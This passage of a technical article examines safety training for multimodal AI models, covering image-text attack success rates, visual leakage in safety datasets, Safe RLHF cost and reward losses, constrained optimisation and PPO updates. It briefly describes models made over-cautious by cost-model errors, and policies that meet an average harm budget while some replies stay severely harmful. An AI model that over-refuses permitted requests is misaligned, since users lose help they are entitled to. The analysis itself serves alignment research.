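GPT-4o also judges the finished models, so a model trained on its labels could score well by learning GPT-4o's preferences, including any that people do not share.

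### Testing whether the images matter

A dataset with images can still teach a model nothing about them if the text alone makes each request harmful. Ji and colleagues tested for this by giving two models the prompts from three datasets, first without the images and then with them. One of the datasets was MM-SafetyBench, which pairs harmful questions with generated pictures, images of written words, or both. The table shows the attack success rates, as judged by GPT-4o.

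| Dataset | Model | Text alone (%) | Text and image (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.0 | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.2 | 12.1 | 11.9 |
| BeaverTails-V | Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.6 | 27.6 | 24.0 |
| SPA-VL | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.3 | 40.1 | 18.8 |
| MM-SafetyBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.1 | 23.3 | 19.2 |
| BeaverTails-V | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.9 | 56.5 | 21.6 |

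Ji and colleagues conclude that images in earlier datasets add little to the harm, while those in BeaverTails-V add more. The results for Qwen2-VL support this, but for LLaVA-1.5 the three rises differ by at most 3 points. LLaVA-1.5 also becomes much more compliant when it receives a blank image, so most of its rise may not depend on what the images show. A third condition, with a blank or unrelated image, would have separated the effect of the images' content from the effect of adding any image.

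The text-only rates may also be too low. Many prompts refer to "the image", and a model given no image may reply that it cannot see one, which counts as a safe reply. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report a result in *VLSBench* that fits this explanation. When they removed the images from 200 prompts with harmless wording, Qwen2-VL-7B's refusals rose from 1% to 19.5%.

### When the text gives away the image

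Hu and colleagues examined the same weakness from the side of the text. They use the term visual safety information leakage for cases where the question already reveals the harmful content of the picture. For example, a question that asks for help with an online gambling site does not need a picture of gambling. In formal terms, a pair leaks if a safety judge calls it unsafe and reaches the same verdict from the text alone:

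J(text, image) = J(text) = unsafe

They applied this test to four existing datasets, using Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety classifier that accepts images, as the judge. It rated 54.8% of the SafeBench pairs unsafe, and nearly all of these (54.4% of the dataset) were also rated unsafe from the text alone. The difference was below 1 percentage point on all four datasets. But a judge that made little use of the images would produce the same result, and Ji and colleagues found that this classifier labelled only 64% of BeaverTails-V examples correctly.

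The training experiments are stronger evidence. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models on safety examples with or without images, then tested them on leaky datasets such as VLSafe and on VLSBench, a new dataset built to avoid leaks. The figures are percentages of safe replies.

| Model and safety training | VLSafe (%) | VLSBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 25.3 | 6.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, text only | 99.6 | 14.0 |
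| LLaVA-1.5-7B, with images | 96.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 77.5 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text only | 99.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, with images | 99.2 | 78.4 |

On VLSafe, text-only training did at least as well as training with images, so a good score there is weak evidence that a model understands harmful pictures. On VLSBench, training with images did better by 7 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11 for Qwen2-VL. But text-only training still produced more than four-fifths of Qwen2-VL's improvement, so refusal learned from text can carry over to prompts whose text doesn't reveal the harmful content of the image.

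Leakage may also explain part of an apparent conflict with Lee and colleagues, who found that text-only safety training hardly helped when requests came with images. Text-only training should help most when the harm is visible in the text. The two teams also used different models and training data, so leakage is probably not the whole explanation.

VLSBench has 2,241 image-question pairs in six categories. GPT-4o or Qwen2-VL-72B first wrote a harmful question to go with a picture. GPT-4o then rewrote the question to remove whatever the picture already showed. One pair combines a picture of drugs and syringes with a question about getting fast results from "this equipment". GPT-4o removed mismatched or harmless pairs, and the researchers reviewed the rest by hand.

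Scores on VLSBench are hard to compare between studies. Hu and colleagues measured 21.4% safe replies for GPT-4o, while Cai and colleagues later reported 69.5%. The model version, the prompt or the judge must account for the difference. The dataset also leaves out harmless pairs on purpose, so a model could score well by refusing every question about a sensitive picture.

BeaverTails-V has no step for removing prompts whose text reveals the harmful aim without the image, and some of its prompts do this. One published example asks how to manipulate or coerce colleagues without being noticed, which is harmful even without the accompanying picture of a man in a suit pulling strings attached to another person. A cost model trained on many such pairs could learn to judge the words and largely ignore the image. Scoring the same pairs without the images would show how much the model relies on the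 text, but Ji and colleagues do not report such a test.

### The reward loss and the cost loss

Ji and colleagues started both scoring models from LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the text-only version, Dai and colleagues replaced a language model's final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the model so that these numbers match the labels.

The reward model uses the standard pairwise loss, the average of −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)), with the more helpful reply as the preferred one.

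The cost model uses a similar loss for the safety ranking, and adds a sign term for the safe and unsafe labels:

cost loss = average of −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) + k · average of [−log σ(s₁ · C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ · C(less harmful))]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the labels of the two replies, with +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. The weight k sets how much the sign term counts. Dai and colleagues' original formula omits k, which is equivalent to setting k = 1.

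The notation in both papers can mislead because both losses label the two replies y_w and y_l, for winner and loser. The winner is the more helpful reply in the reward loss but the more harmful one in the cost loss. Dai and colleagues say so explicitly for the cost loss. Ji and colleagues adopt the formula without repeating this, but the winner must mean the same thing there. The ranking term in the cost loss raises the winner's score, while the sign term pushes the scores of safe replies to zero or below. If the winner were the safer reply, the two terms would push a safe winner's score in opposite directions.

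Suppose the cost model gives a harmful reply a score of +1.2 and a safe reply a score of −0.8. The difference is 2, so the pair loss is −log σ(2) = 0.127, using natural logarithms. Now add 3 to both scores:

| | Original scores | After adding 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of harmful reply | +1.2 | +4.2 |
| Score of safe reply | −0.8 | +2.2 |
| Pair loss | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Sign loss, harmful reply | 0.263 | 0.015 |
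| Sign loss, safe reply | 0.371 | 2.305 |
| Total with k = 1 | 0.761 | 2.447 |

The pair loss stays the same because it depends only on the difference between the two scores. But the safe reply's score is now on the unsafe side of zero, so its sign loss rises from 0.371 to 2.305. The sign term therefore makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe scores.

Dai and colleagues explain the sign term as a comparison with an imaginary reply whose cost is zero, exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. A harmful reply should have a higher cost than the imaginary one, and a harmless reply should have a lower cost. The sign term is then the ordinary pairwise loss applied to these extra comparisons, and nobody has to write the imaginary reply.

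The reward model needs no such reference point, because adding 3 to every reward would not change which replies training favours. The same shift in costs could make a safe policy appear to exceed its safety budget, and training would then make it more cautious.

Dai and colleagues also include an optional penalty on the square of each score to discourage extreme values. This penalty pulls every score towards zero whether or not the reply is safe, so it cannot replace the sign term.

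The cost model also needs the rankings. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, safety improved much less than with the full cost model. A classifier learns only whether a reply is harmful, while rankings also show which of two harmful replies is worse. This matters for BeaverTails-V because its severity grades do not appear in the cost loss, so the model can learn only from the rankings to give a severely harmful reply a higher cost than a mildly harmful one.

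### How accuracy changes with more data

Ji and colleagues trained both models on between 5,000 and 30,000 pairs. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that a model orders the same way as the label. Sign accuracy is how accurately the cost model separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

| Training pairs | Reward model, ranking (%) | Cost model, ranking (%) | Cost model, sign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
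| 5,000 | 82.2 | 54.5 | 66.1 |
| 10,000 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 87.8 |
| 15,000 | 84.5 | 79.3 | 87.8 |
| 20,000 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 88.7 |
| 25,000 | 85.8 | 79.7 | 88.8 |
| 30,000 | 86.3 | 80.4 | 89.7 |

With 5,000 pairs, the cost model had learned almost nothing. Random guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly. The error rates that Ji and colleagues publish for their safety filter, Beaver-Guard-V, imply that about 63% of its test examples were unsafe. If the cost model's test set had a similar mix, calling every reply unsafe would give a sign accuracy (the share of replies correctly labelled safe or unsafe) of about 63%, only 3 points below the model's.

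Ji and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the complexity of safety constraints. But ranking accuracy rises by 22 points between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, then by less than 4 points over the next 20,000. If safety were simply harder to learn, accuracy would probably rise more gradually. The smallest training run may have been too short or badly tuned. Each size has only one published result, so an unlucky run is also possible.

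Even with 30,000 pairs, the cost model's ranking accuracy is 6 points below the reward model's. Safety could be harder to rank for several reasons. Helpfulness often shows in the text itself, since longer, better-organised replies tend to be more helpful, while harm depends more on the user's intent and sometimes on the image. Many pairs may also contain two safe replies, or two equally harmful ones, so their order is close to arbitrary. The cost model also has to fit both the ranking and the sign.

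The text-only results suggest that the gap between the reward and cost models is not inevitable. Over Dai and colleagues' three rounds of training, the reward model's ranking accuracy was between 76% and 78% and the cost model's was between 74% and 76%, with the cost model slightly ahead in the second round. Both were less accurate than the multimodal models trained on 30,000 pairs, even though judging images as well as text should be harder. The multimodal models may have done better because GPT-4o probably labels more consistently than 70 people do, and because Ji and colleagues chose replies that differed as much as possible. High accuracy on such pairs does not guarantee that a model can rank the more similar replies that one policy writes to the same prompt.

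### What an error in five comparisons means for training

With a ranking accuracy of 80.4%, the cost model ranks about one pair in five differently from the label. It could differ from people's judgement more often. For example, if the labels matched people's judgement 90% of the time and the two kinds of error were unrelated, the cost model would match people's judgement on about 74% of pairs (0.804 × 0.9 + 0.196 × 0.1).

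The effect of the cost model's errors on training depends on which pairs it gets wrong. Confusing two replies that are almost equally harmful does little damage. Random errors partly cancel out, because each update averages over many replies, so they mainly slow training down. Consistent errors are more serious, because the policy learns from them. If the cost model gave a high score to any reply that mentions bleach, the policy would learn to avoid the word and would stop answering a parent who asks what to move out of a toddler's reach.

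Sign errors become more important as the policy improves. Suppose the cost model correctly classifies 90% of unsafe replies and 90% of safe ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 replies from an early policy, 63% of which are unsafe, and 1,000 from a later policy, 5% of which are unsafe.

| | Early policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies scored as unsafe | 567 | 45 |
| Safe replies scored as unsafe | 37 | 95 |
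| Share of "unsafe" scores that are wrong | 6% | 68% |

For the later policy, most replies scored as unsafe are actually safe. This may not matter much if their scores are only slightly above zero, but if the scores are high, training will penalise good answers and encourage over-refusal. The same errors can also shift the average cost that training compares with the safety budget.

The cost model may also become less accurate as the policy changes, because it has to score replies unlike those it was trained on. Dai and colleagues dealt with this by collecting new replies from the latest model in each round and retraining both scoring models. From the second round they also added prompts written to expose the model's weaknesses, and the cost model's sign accuracy fell from 95.6% to 84.5%. BeaverTails-V is a fixed dataset of replies from other models, so accuracy measured on it describes the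 scoring models before the policy starts to change.

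## The constrained problem and its min-max form

The reward model and the cost model each give every reply a score. The simplest way to combine the scores is to subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, but the developer has to choose the multiple in advance. If it is too small, the model stays harmful, and if it is too large, the model refuses too much. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues developed for text-only models, instead adjusts the multiple during training until the model meets the safety budget.

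### A limit on the average, not on every reply

Dai and colleagues state the task as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard framework in reinforcement learning in which a decision-maker moves from state to state by choosing actions and collects rewards and costs. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep each expected cost within its limit. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward and cost models score only finished replies, so the problem is to choose how much probability the policy gives each complete reply.

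Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit as a condition on single replies: every reply that the policy can produce must have a cost of zero or less. A language model cannot meet this condition exactly, because it gives at least a tiny probability to every possible string of tokens, including harmful ones. They therefore replaced it with a condition on the average:

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ 0

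Here J_R is the average reward and J_C is the average cost minus the safety budget. Both averages cover the training prompts and the policy's replies to them. Dai and colleagues set the budget at 0 in their first round of training and at −3 in the next two, so the average reply in those two rounds had to be well within the safe range.

A small example shows what this change does. Suppose a model can answer a risky question in only two ways:

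| Reply | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | +1 |
| Guarded answer, which leaves out the dangerous part | 0.6 | −0.5 |

If a share p of its replies are full answers, the average reward is 0.6 + 0.4p and the average cost is 1.5p − 0.5. With a budget of 0, p can be at most one third. Every extra full answer adds reward, so the best policy sets p to one third, which gives an average reward of 0.733. Under the original condition on single replies, it could give no full answers and the average reward would be 0.6. The average condition therefore allows a third of the replies to be ones the cost model scores as unsafe. A stricter budget reduces this share to one sixth at −0.25 and to zero at −0.5.

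### Turning the limit into a price

Gradient methods, which adjust a model's weights in small steps, cannot easily handle a hard limit. The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price on harm, the multiplier λ, which can be zero or any positive number:

L(policy, λ) = −J_R + λ · J_C

Minimizing L over policies favours high reward and low cost. Maximizing L over λ for each fixed policy enforces the cost limit. A policy that gives full answers half the time has an average reward of 0.8 and an average cost of +0.25, so L = −0.8 + 0.25λ, which grows without bound as λ rises. A policy that gives full answers a fifth of the time has an average reward of 0.68 and an average cost of −0.2, so L = −0.68 − 0.2λ, which has a maximum of −0.68 at λ = 0.

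Maximising over λ therefore gives an infinite penalty to any policy that exceeds the budget and no penalty to any policy that stays within it. The constrained problem is the same as the min-max problem

minimise over policies [ maximum over λ ≥ 0 of (−J_R + λ · J_C) ]

In AI safety, "min-max" also describes adversarial training, in which developers search for the inputs that make a model behave worst and train the model to withstand them. In Safe RLHF, the maximising step changes only the weight on harm, not the prompts or images. A model could solve the Safe RLHF problem perfectly and still fail on an input unlike those in its training data.

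In practice, training reverses the order in the formula, first finding a good policy for the current λ and then correcting λ. The two orders give the same answer under Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy with an average cost strictly below the budget. In the example, a policy that always gives the guarded answer has a cost of −0.5, so the condition holds. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* that such a policy is usually easy to find, since a model that refuses anything doubtful qualifies.

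### Why the KL penalty matters

Replacing a guarded answer with a full one adds 0.4 to the reward and 1.5 to the cost. For a fixed λ, this is worthwhile if 0.4 > 1.5λ, so the two answers balance at λ = 0.4/1.5 ≈ 0.267. The best policy gives only full answers just below this value, with an average cost of +1, and only guarded answers just above it. At the balancing value itself, every mixture of the two is equally good, so even the correct multiplier does not steer the policy towards the correct mixture of one third full answers.

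The KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the starting model, removes this jump. Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time and the KL weight β is 0.2. The best policy for a given λ then satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = (0.4 − 1.5λ) / 0.2

With p at one third, the left side is −0.693, so λ = 0.359. The multiplier must be higher than before because the penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model, which gives too many full answers. Small changes in λ now cause small changes in p, so training can approach the right mixture gradually.

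Four conditions hold at a solution:

- No other policy has a better balance of reward, cost and KL penalty at the final λ.
- The average cost is no higher than the budget.
- λ is not negative.
- Either λ is zero or the average cost equals the budget exactly.

The last condition means that the multiplier λ penalizes harm only when the limit restricts the policy. If the full answer had a cost of −0.1 instead of +1, no mixture could exceed the budget. The multiplier would then be zero, and only the KL penalty would keep the policy from giving full answers more than 88% of the time. When λ is above zero, it measures how much helpfulness a slightly looser limit would add. At λ = 0.359, raising the budget by 0.01 would increase the best achievable reward, after the KL penalty, by about 0.0036.

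### Alternating updates

Training does not know the right multiplier in advance, so it alternates between two steps. The policy step improves the policy for the current λ. The multiplier step then measures the average cost and applies

new λ = the larger of 0 and (old λ + α · J_C)

where α is the step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the budget and falls when the policy is inside it. The table follows the example from λ = 0, on the assumption that each policy step finds the best policy for the current λ.

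| Round | λ, with α = 0.2 | Full answers (%) | λ, with α = 1 | Full answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| 2 | 0.164 | 68 | 0.821 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.269 | 50 | 0.344 | 36 |
| 4 | 0.318 | 41 | 0.382 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.339 | 37 | 0.326 | 39 |
| 6 | 0.349 | 35 | 0.411 | 25 |
| Eventually | 0.359 | 33 | alternates between 0.216 and 0.608 | alternates between 59 and 7 |

The policy settles on the correct mixture with the small step, but with the large one λ overshoots each time, and the policy ends up swinging between too much harm and too much caution. In this example, the policy doesn't settle for any α above 0.8. Real training has other causes of oscillation, such as noisy estimates of the average cost and policy steps that stop well short of the best policy.

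Dai and colleagues used a different multiplier step:

log(new λ) = log(old λ) + α · λ · J_C

This keeps λ above zero, but it also makes λ slow to react when it is small. With α = 0.04, the value in their second and third rounds, and an average cost 1 above the budget, λ takes about 13 updates to double from 1 and about 1,250 to double from 0.01. They say the multiplier quickly reflects any change in harm, but by their formula this is true only if λ is not close to zero.

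Their policy step also differs from the simple version. They divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier does not produce very large updates, and they attach half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost. The KL penalty therefore grows in proportion to 1 + λ, so it still restrains the policy from moving away from its starting point when λ puts a large weight on harm. A separate term, which is not part of the min-max problem, trains the policy on ordinary instruction data to preserve its general skills.

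In Dai and colleagues' tests, the share of replies that people labelled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5% over three rounds of training. Each round also used new data and new scoring models, so the multiplier does not explain the whole drop. To isolate its effect, they compared Safe RLHF with training at seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still rated those models below the Safe RLHF model.

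With a KL penalty, fixing the weight at the final multiplier should in theory lead to the same policy. Safe RLHF may have done better because it found a value that the seven weights missed, or because changing the weight during training helps in itself. A run with the weight fixed at the final multiplier would separate these explanations. The test is also flawed because, as Wachi and colleagues note, Dai and colleagues measured helpfulness on the same provocative prompts as safety. In early trials by Wachi and colleagues, GPT-4 gave safety-trained models higher helpfulness scores on such prompts than people thought they deserved.

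### How a cap can defeat the limit

If no policy can meet the budget, the multiplier never stops rising. In the example, this would happen with a budget of −0.6, since even a policy that gives only guarded answers has a cost of −0.5. A very large multiplier can also outweigh the reward, so that the policy learns only to avoid harm. Developers can prevent this by capping λ, as Ji and colleagues did after finding that multimodal training could otherwise collapse.

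But a cap on the multiplier also restricts the penalty for exceeding the cost limit. Suppose the cap in the example is 0.2 and the KL penalty is unchanged. Once the multiplier reaches 0.2, the best policy gives full answers 62% of the time, with an average cost of +0.43. This exceeds the limit, and further training will not correct it because the multiplier cannot rise any more. Without the KL penalty the result is worse, because the policy gives only full answers.

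Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) state in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* that a min-max problem with a restricted range of multipliers is equivalent to the constrained problem if the range contains a multiplier that solves the original problem. In the example, the cap must therefore be at least 0.359.

A developer does not know this number beforehand, but Wachi and colleagues give an upper bound for it:

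λ at the solution ≤ (value of the best policy − value of a safe policy) / (budget − cost of the safe policy)

"Value" here means average reward minus the KL penalty. In the example, the best policy within the budget has a value of 0.722. The policy that gives only guarded answers has a value of 0.461 and a cost 0.5 below the budget. Dividing the difference in value, 0.261, by 0.5 gives a bound of about 0.52, so any cap above that is high enough. For a real model, the value of the best policy is unknown, but an overestimate still gives a valid bound.

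The right cap also depends on the units of the scoring models. If the cost model doubled all its scores, the example would need a multiplier of only 0.18, and a cap of 0.2 would be enough. A cap that worked in one project is therefore a poor guide to the right cap for another with different scoring models. The multiplier's behaviour during training is more useful. If the multiplier stays at the cap while the average cost remains above the budget, the cap is too low, the budget is impossible to meet, or the policy has not yet had time to adjust.

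### What an average can hide

Even a policy that meets the limit can behave badly. Suppose 90% of its replies have a cost of −0.5 and 10% have a cost of +4. The average is −0.05, which is within a budget of 0, although one reply in ten is severely harmful. If instead 99% of replies had a cost of +0.01 and 1% had a cost of −1, the average would be just below zero, although nearly every reply would be slightly unsafe. A budget of 0 on the average cost therefore sets no maximum on the share of unsafe replies.

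The average is also over prompts, so safe replies on some subjects can offset harmful replies on others. Adding easy, harmless prompts to the training set lowers the average cost without making the model safer on the difficult ones. Constrained Markov decision processes allow several costs, each with its own limit and multiplier, so developers could limit each kind of harm separately. This would stop safe replies on one subject from offsetting harmful replies on another, but each limit would still apply to an average.

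All of these limits depend on the cost model. If it assigned the full answer in the example a cost of +0.1 instead of +1, the policy could give full answers 83% of the time and still appear to be within the budget, even though its average cost on the correct scale would be +0.75. The min-max method would have solved the problem as specified, and nothing in the training record would show the error.

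Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with a narrower problem. Training estimates the average cost from a sample of replies, so a policy may seem to meet the limit by luck. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains the policy under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

average cost + K · standard deviation of the cost ≤ threshold

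K is larger when the developer wants more confidence or has fewer replies to measure. The method then tests the finished policy on prompts held out from training. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost and releases the policy only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the method's chance of releasing a policy whose average cost is too high is at most δ, a value the developer chooses. The proof assumes that the test samples are independent, that their average follows a normal distribution, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Assuming a normal distribution is reasonable for large samples, and the proof also works with a different bound that requires a known range of costs instead. The assumption about prompts is harder to defend, since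 people who want harmful help change their wording when a model refuses.

The guarantee still concerns the average. The policy with 10% severely harmful replies has a standard deviation of 1.35. With δ at 0.1, a test on 1,000 replies would give an upper bound of about +0.005 and reject the policy. A test on 2,000 replies would give about −0.011 and accept it, because more data brings the bound closer to the true average, which is below zero.

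A further weakness is that the zero threshold has no fixed connection to safety, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model without the sign term. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the average cost is below that threshold.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF produced no unsafe policy by this measure. This is consistent with the theorem, but 30 trials can rule out only failure rates above roughly 10%. HC-RLHF was also compared with Safe RLHF at five thresholds. Both methods met the three looser ones, but only HC-RLHF met the two strictest, −9 and −12. Each result in this comparison comes from a single run.

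### Training for one aim at a time

SACPO, a method by Wachi and colleagues, avoids updating the multiplier during training. It relies on the KL penalty, which makes the best policy for the constrained problem equal to the best policy for reward alone, with each reply's probability multiplied by e^(−λ · cost / β) and rescaled. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first and then for safety, and should in theory reach the same policy as by training for both together.

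The example confirms this. The starting model gives the two answers equal probability. Training for reward alone multiplies the odds of a full answer by e^(0.4/0.2), or 7.39, which makes 88% of answers full. Training for safety with λ = 0.359 then multiplies the odds by e^(−1.5 × 0.359/0.2), or 0.068. The odds fall to 0.5, or one full answer for every two guarded ones. Reversing the order of the two steps gives the same result.

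Each step can use DPO, so SACPO needs neither a reward model nor a cost model, and the two datasets can contain different prompts. The method does not provide the right value of λ for the second step. Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values. They also trained one safety model with a λ that was certainly too high, then averaged its weights with those of the helpfulness model in different proportions to produce intermediate models without more training. In theory, intermediate multipliers correspond to averaging the logarithms of the two models' probabilities, so averaging their weights is only an approximation.

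They also derive bounds on how far the result can fall short in reward or exceed the safety limit. These bounds grow exponentially with the errors in the learned scores and with the gap between the λ used and the correct one. They assume that the true reward and safety scores are linear functions of known features of the prompt and reply.

In tests on the same 7-billion-parameter model that Dai and colleagues started from, GPT-4 preferred the better SACPO models to the Safe RLHF models on both helpfulness and safety. The tests used 129 harmless prompts for helpfulness and 83 provocative ones for safety, which is fairer than using one set for both. The order of the steps made a visible difference at one setting, although in theory it should not matter. The theory assumes that each step finds the best possible policy, which real training does not do.

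### What the convergence proofs cover

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, object that SACPO's error has no upper limit if the chosen λ is wrong. Their method learns λ while still using DPO. It first trains a model on helpfulness comparisons with ordinary DPO. It then trains the policy on safety comparisons, using the fact that the best policy for a given λ reveals the cost of each reply:

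cost = (1/λ) · [reward − β · log(new probability / starting probability)] + a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt

In the example, with λ = 0.359, the first part is 3.01 for the full answer and 1.51 for the guarded one. Their difference, 1.5, is the true difference in cost. The method can therefore adjust the policy until these implied costs match the safety comparisons, with the helpfulness model supplying the rewards. After each round, people label a sample of replies as safe or unsafe, and the method uses the labels to estimate the average cost and update λ. It keeps λ between zero and twice an upper bound like the one Wachi and colleagues derive, so in theory the cap on λ does not prevent the method from enforcing the cost limit.

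Du and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward and the excess cost both shrink in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds, apart from errors caused by limited data. But the result applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, not to the last one. In the oscillating example, the two policies give full answers 59% and 7% of the time, which averages to one third. Choosing between them at random meets the budget on average, but half the time it yields a policy with a cost of +0.39. Developers normally release one model, and the theorem provides no way to choose which round to take it from.

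The size of the error terms is also a problem, because it depends on the number of possible prompts and replies, which is extremely large for language. The theorem shows that more data and more rounds help, but a developer cannot use it to estimate how much harm to expect from a particular model.

The version Du and colleagues tested is also simpler than the one in the proof. Most runs used a fixed λ between 1 and 4, and the adaptive run took its cost estimates from Dai and colleagues' published cost model instead of from people. On the test set from the Safe RLHF project, the third-round Safe RLHF model still scored better than all the new models. The new models did best on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Models from the Safe RLHF project scored both tests, which may favour the Safe RLHF model.

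All these proofs assume that training can set the probability of each reply freely. Average reward and average cost are then linear in the probabilities, and the KL penalty is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. Real training instead changes the weights of a neural network, and the probabilities depend on those weights in a non-convex way. Training can therefore stop at a policy that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. Du and colleagues leave this case to future work.

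Liu and colleagues allow for non-convex policies and prove that alternating updates approach a point that no small change improves. But their proof requires the objective to curve downwards in the maximising variable. The Lagrangian is linear in λ, so it does not meet this condition. Subtracting a small multiple of λ² would add the curvature, but the penalty for exceeding the budget would then be finite, and the policy could cause some excess harm in return for more reward.

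For a neural network, the min-max form does not guarantee that the final model meets its safety budget. Developers have to measure the cost of fresh replies from the exact model they plan to release. They also have to compare that cost with those of models saved earlier in training, in case training was oscillating and stopped at a bad point.

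## Safe RLHF-V: training with a reward model and a cost model

Safe RLHF-V applies the min-max method to multimodal models, using the reward model and the cost model trained on BeaverTails-V. Ji and colleagues tried the method on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. GPT-4o judged the trained models more helpful and safer than the originals in every test. But training for safety alone made two of the three models considerably safer than Safe RLHF-V did.

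### Scoring a batch of replies

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts and images. The policy writes a reply to each, and the reward model and the cost model both score the finished reply. As in the text-only version, the KL penalty lowers the reward and raises the cost of a reply that has become more likely than it was under the starting model.

A raw score does not show whether training should encourage a reply. A reward of 0.6 is good if the policy's replies to that prompt usually get 0.3, but poor if they usually get 0.9. Training therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better a reply scores than expected. A further network, the critic, normally predicts the expected score and revises its prediction after every token. Ji and colleagues use generalised advantage estimation, a method from 2015 that turns these predictions into an advantage for each token. Without discounting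 of later scores, it works as follows:

δ(t) = score received at token t + V(after token t) − V(before token t)

advantage(t) = δ(t) + w · δ(t+1) + w² · δ(t+2) + …

V is the critic's prediction of the score still to come, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later tokens. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.3 before a token and 0.7 after it, that token has a δ of 0.4. Training can then favour the tokens that improved a reply.

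Safe RLHF-V computes one advantage for reward and another for cost, then combines them:

combined advantage = [1/(1+λ)] · reward advantage − [λ/(1+λ)] · cost advantage

The two weights always add up to 1. At λ = 4, for example, cost has 80% of the weight.

The earlier example of the risky question shows the effect. The full answer has a reward of 1.0 and a cost of +1, and the guarded answer has a reward of 0.6 and a cost of −0.5. If the policy gives each half the time, the expected reward is 0.8 and the expected cost is +0.25. Leaving out the KL penalty, the advantages are:

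| Reply | Reward advantage | Cost advantage | Combined, λ = 0 | Combined, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | +0.2 | +0.75 | +0.2 | −0.275 |
| Guarded answer | −0.2 | −0.75 | −0.2 | +0.275 |

Training makes the full answer more likely when λ is below 0.267 and the guarded answer more likely when λ is above it. At λ = 0.267, the two answers balance.

Safe RLHF takes a lot of memory. Du and colleagues count three models that it has to train: the reward model, the cost model and the policy. A typical implementation also keeps a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL penalty and separate critics for reward and cost, so six networks may be in use at once.

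### The clipped PPO update

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. Writing replies is slow, so trainers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, however, the policy differs from the one that wrote the replies, and the advantages become less reliable the further it moves. PPO therefore limits how much it can gain from changing a token's probability. For each token it maximises

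the smaller of ρ · A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A

Here A is the advantage and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the reply. The clip function limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, or one with a negative advantage 20% less likely. Taking the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values lets PPO correct changes in the wrong direction, so if a token with a positive advantage has become 30% less likely, PPO still raises its probability.

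Clipping limits how far the model moves within one batch, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the starting model over all of training.

In their formulas, Ji and colleagues clip the reward and cost parts separately, then subtract λ times the cost part. The subtraction reverses the effect of clipping on the cost part. For example, a token from the full answer has a cost advantage of +0.75. Read literally, the formula keeps pushing the token's probability down after it has fallen by 20%, where PPO should stop. If the probability has risen by more than 20%, the cost part stops pushing it down, although that is when a correction is most needed.

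This does not affect the first update on each batch, because ρ is still 1, and the KL penalty limits the damage later. The code may also differ from the formula. In their text-only experiment on a model with only 70 million parameters, Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting the weighted cost from the reward before a single PPO update.

### Protecting general ability

Ji and colleagues add a supervised loss to the PPO loss. In each step, the model also learns to imitate good replies from a set of 100,000 ordinary instructions with images. They would have preferred to use the data from the model's original training, but they had no access to it. The full update is

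new weights = old weights − η · (gradient of the combined PPO loss + γ · gradient of the supervised loss)

where η is the step size and γ sets the strength of the supervised part. The factor 1/(1+λ) applies only to the PPO loss, so the supervised part keeps the same weight however strongly training is penalising harm.

This loss is the only part of the method aimed directly at general skills. It probably also discourages over-refusal, since most ordinary instructions should be answered. But imitating stored replies protects skills such as accurate chart reading only indirectly, and the effect depends on what the instructions cover.

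### Two rules for the multiplier

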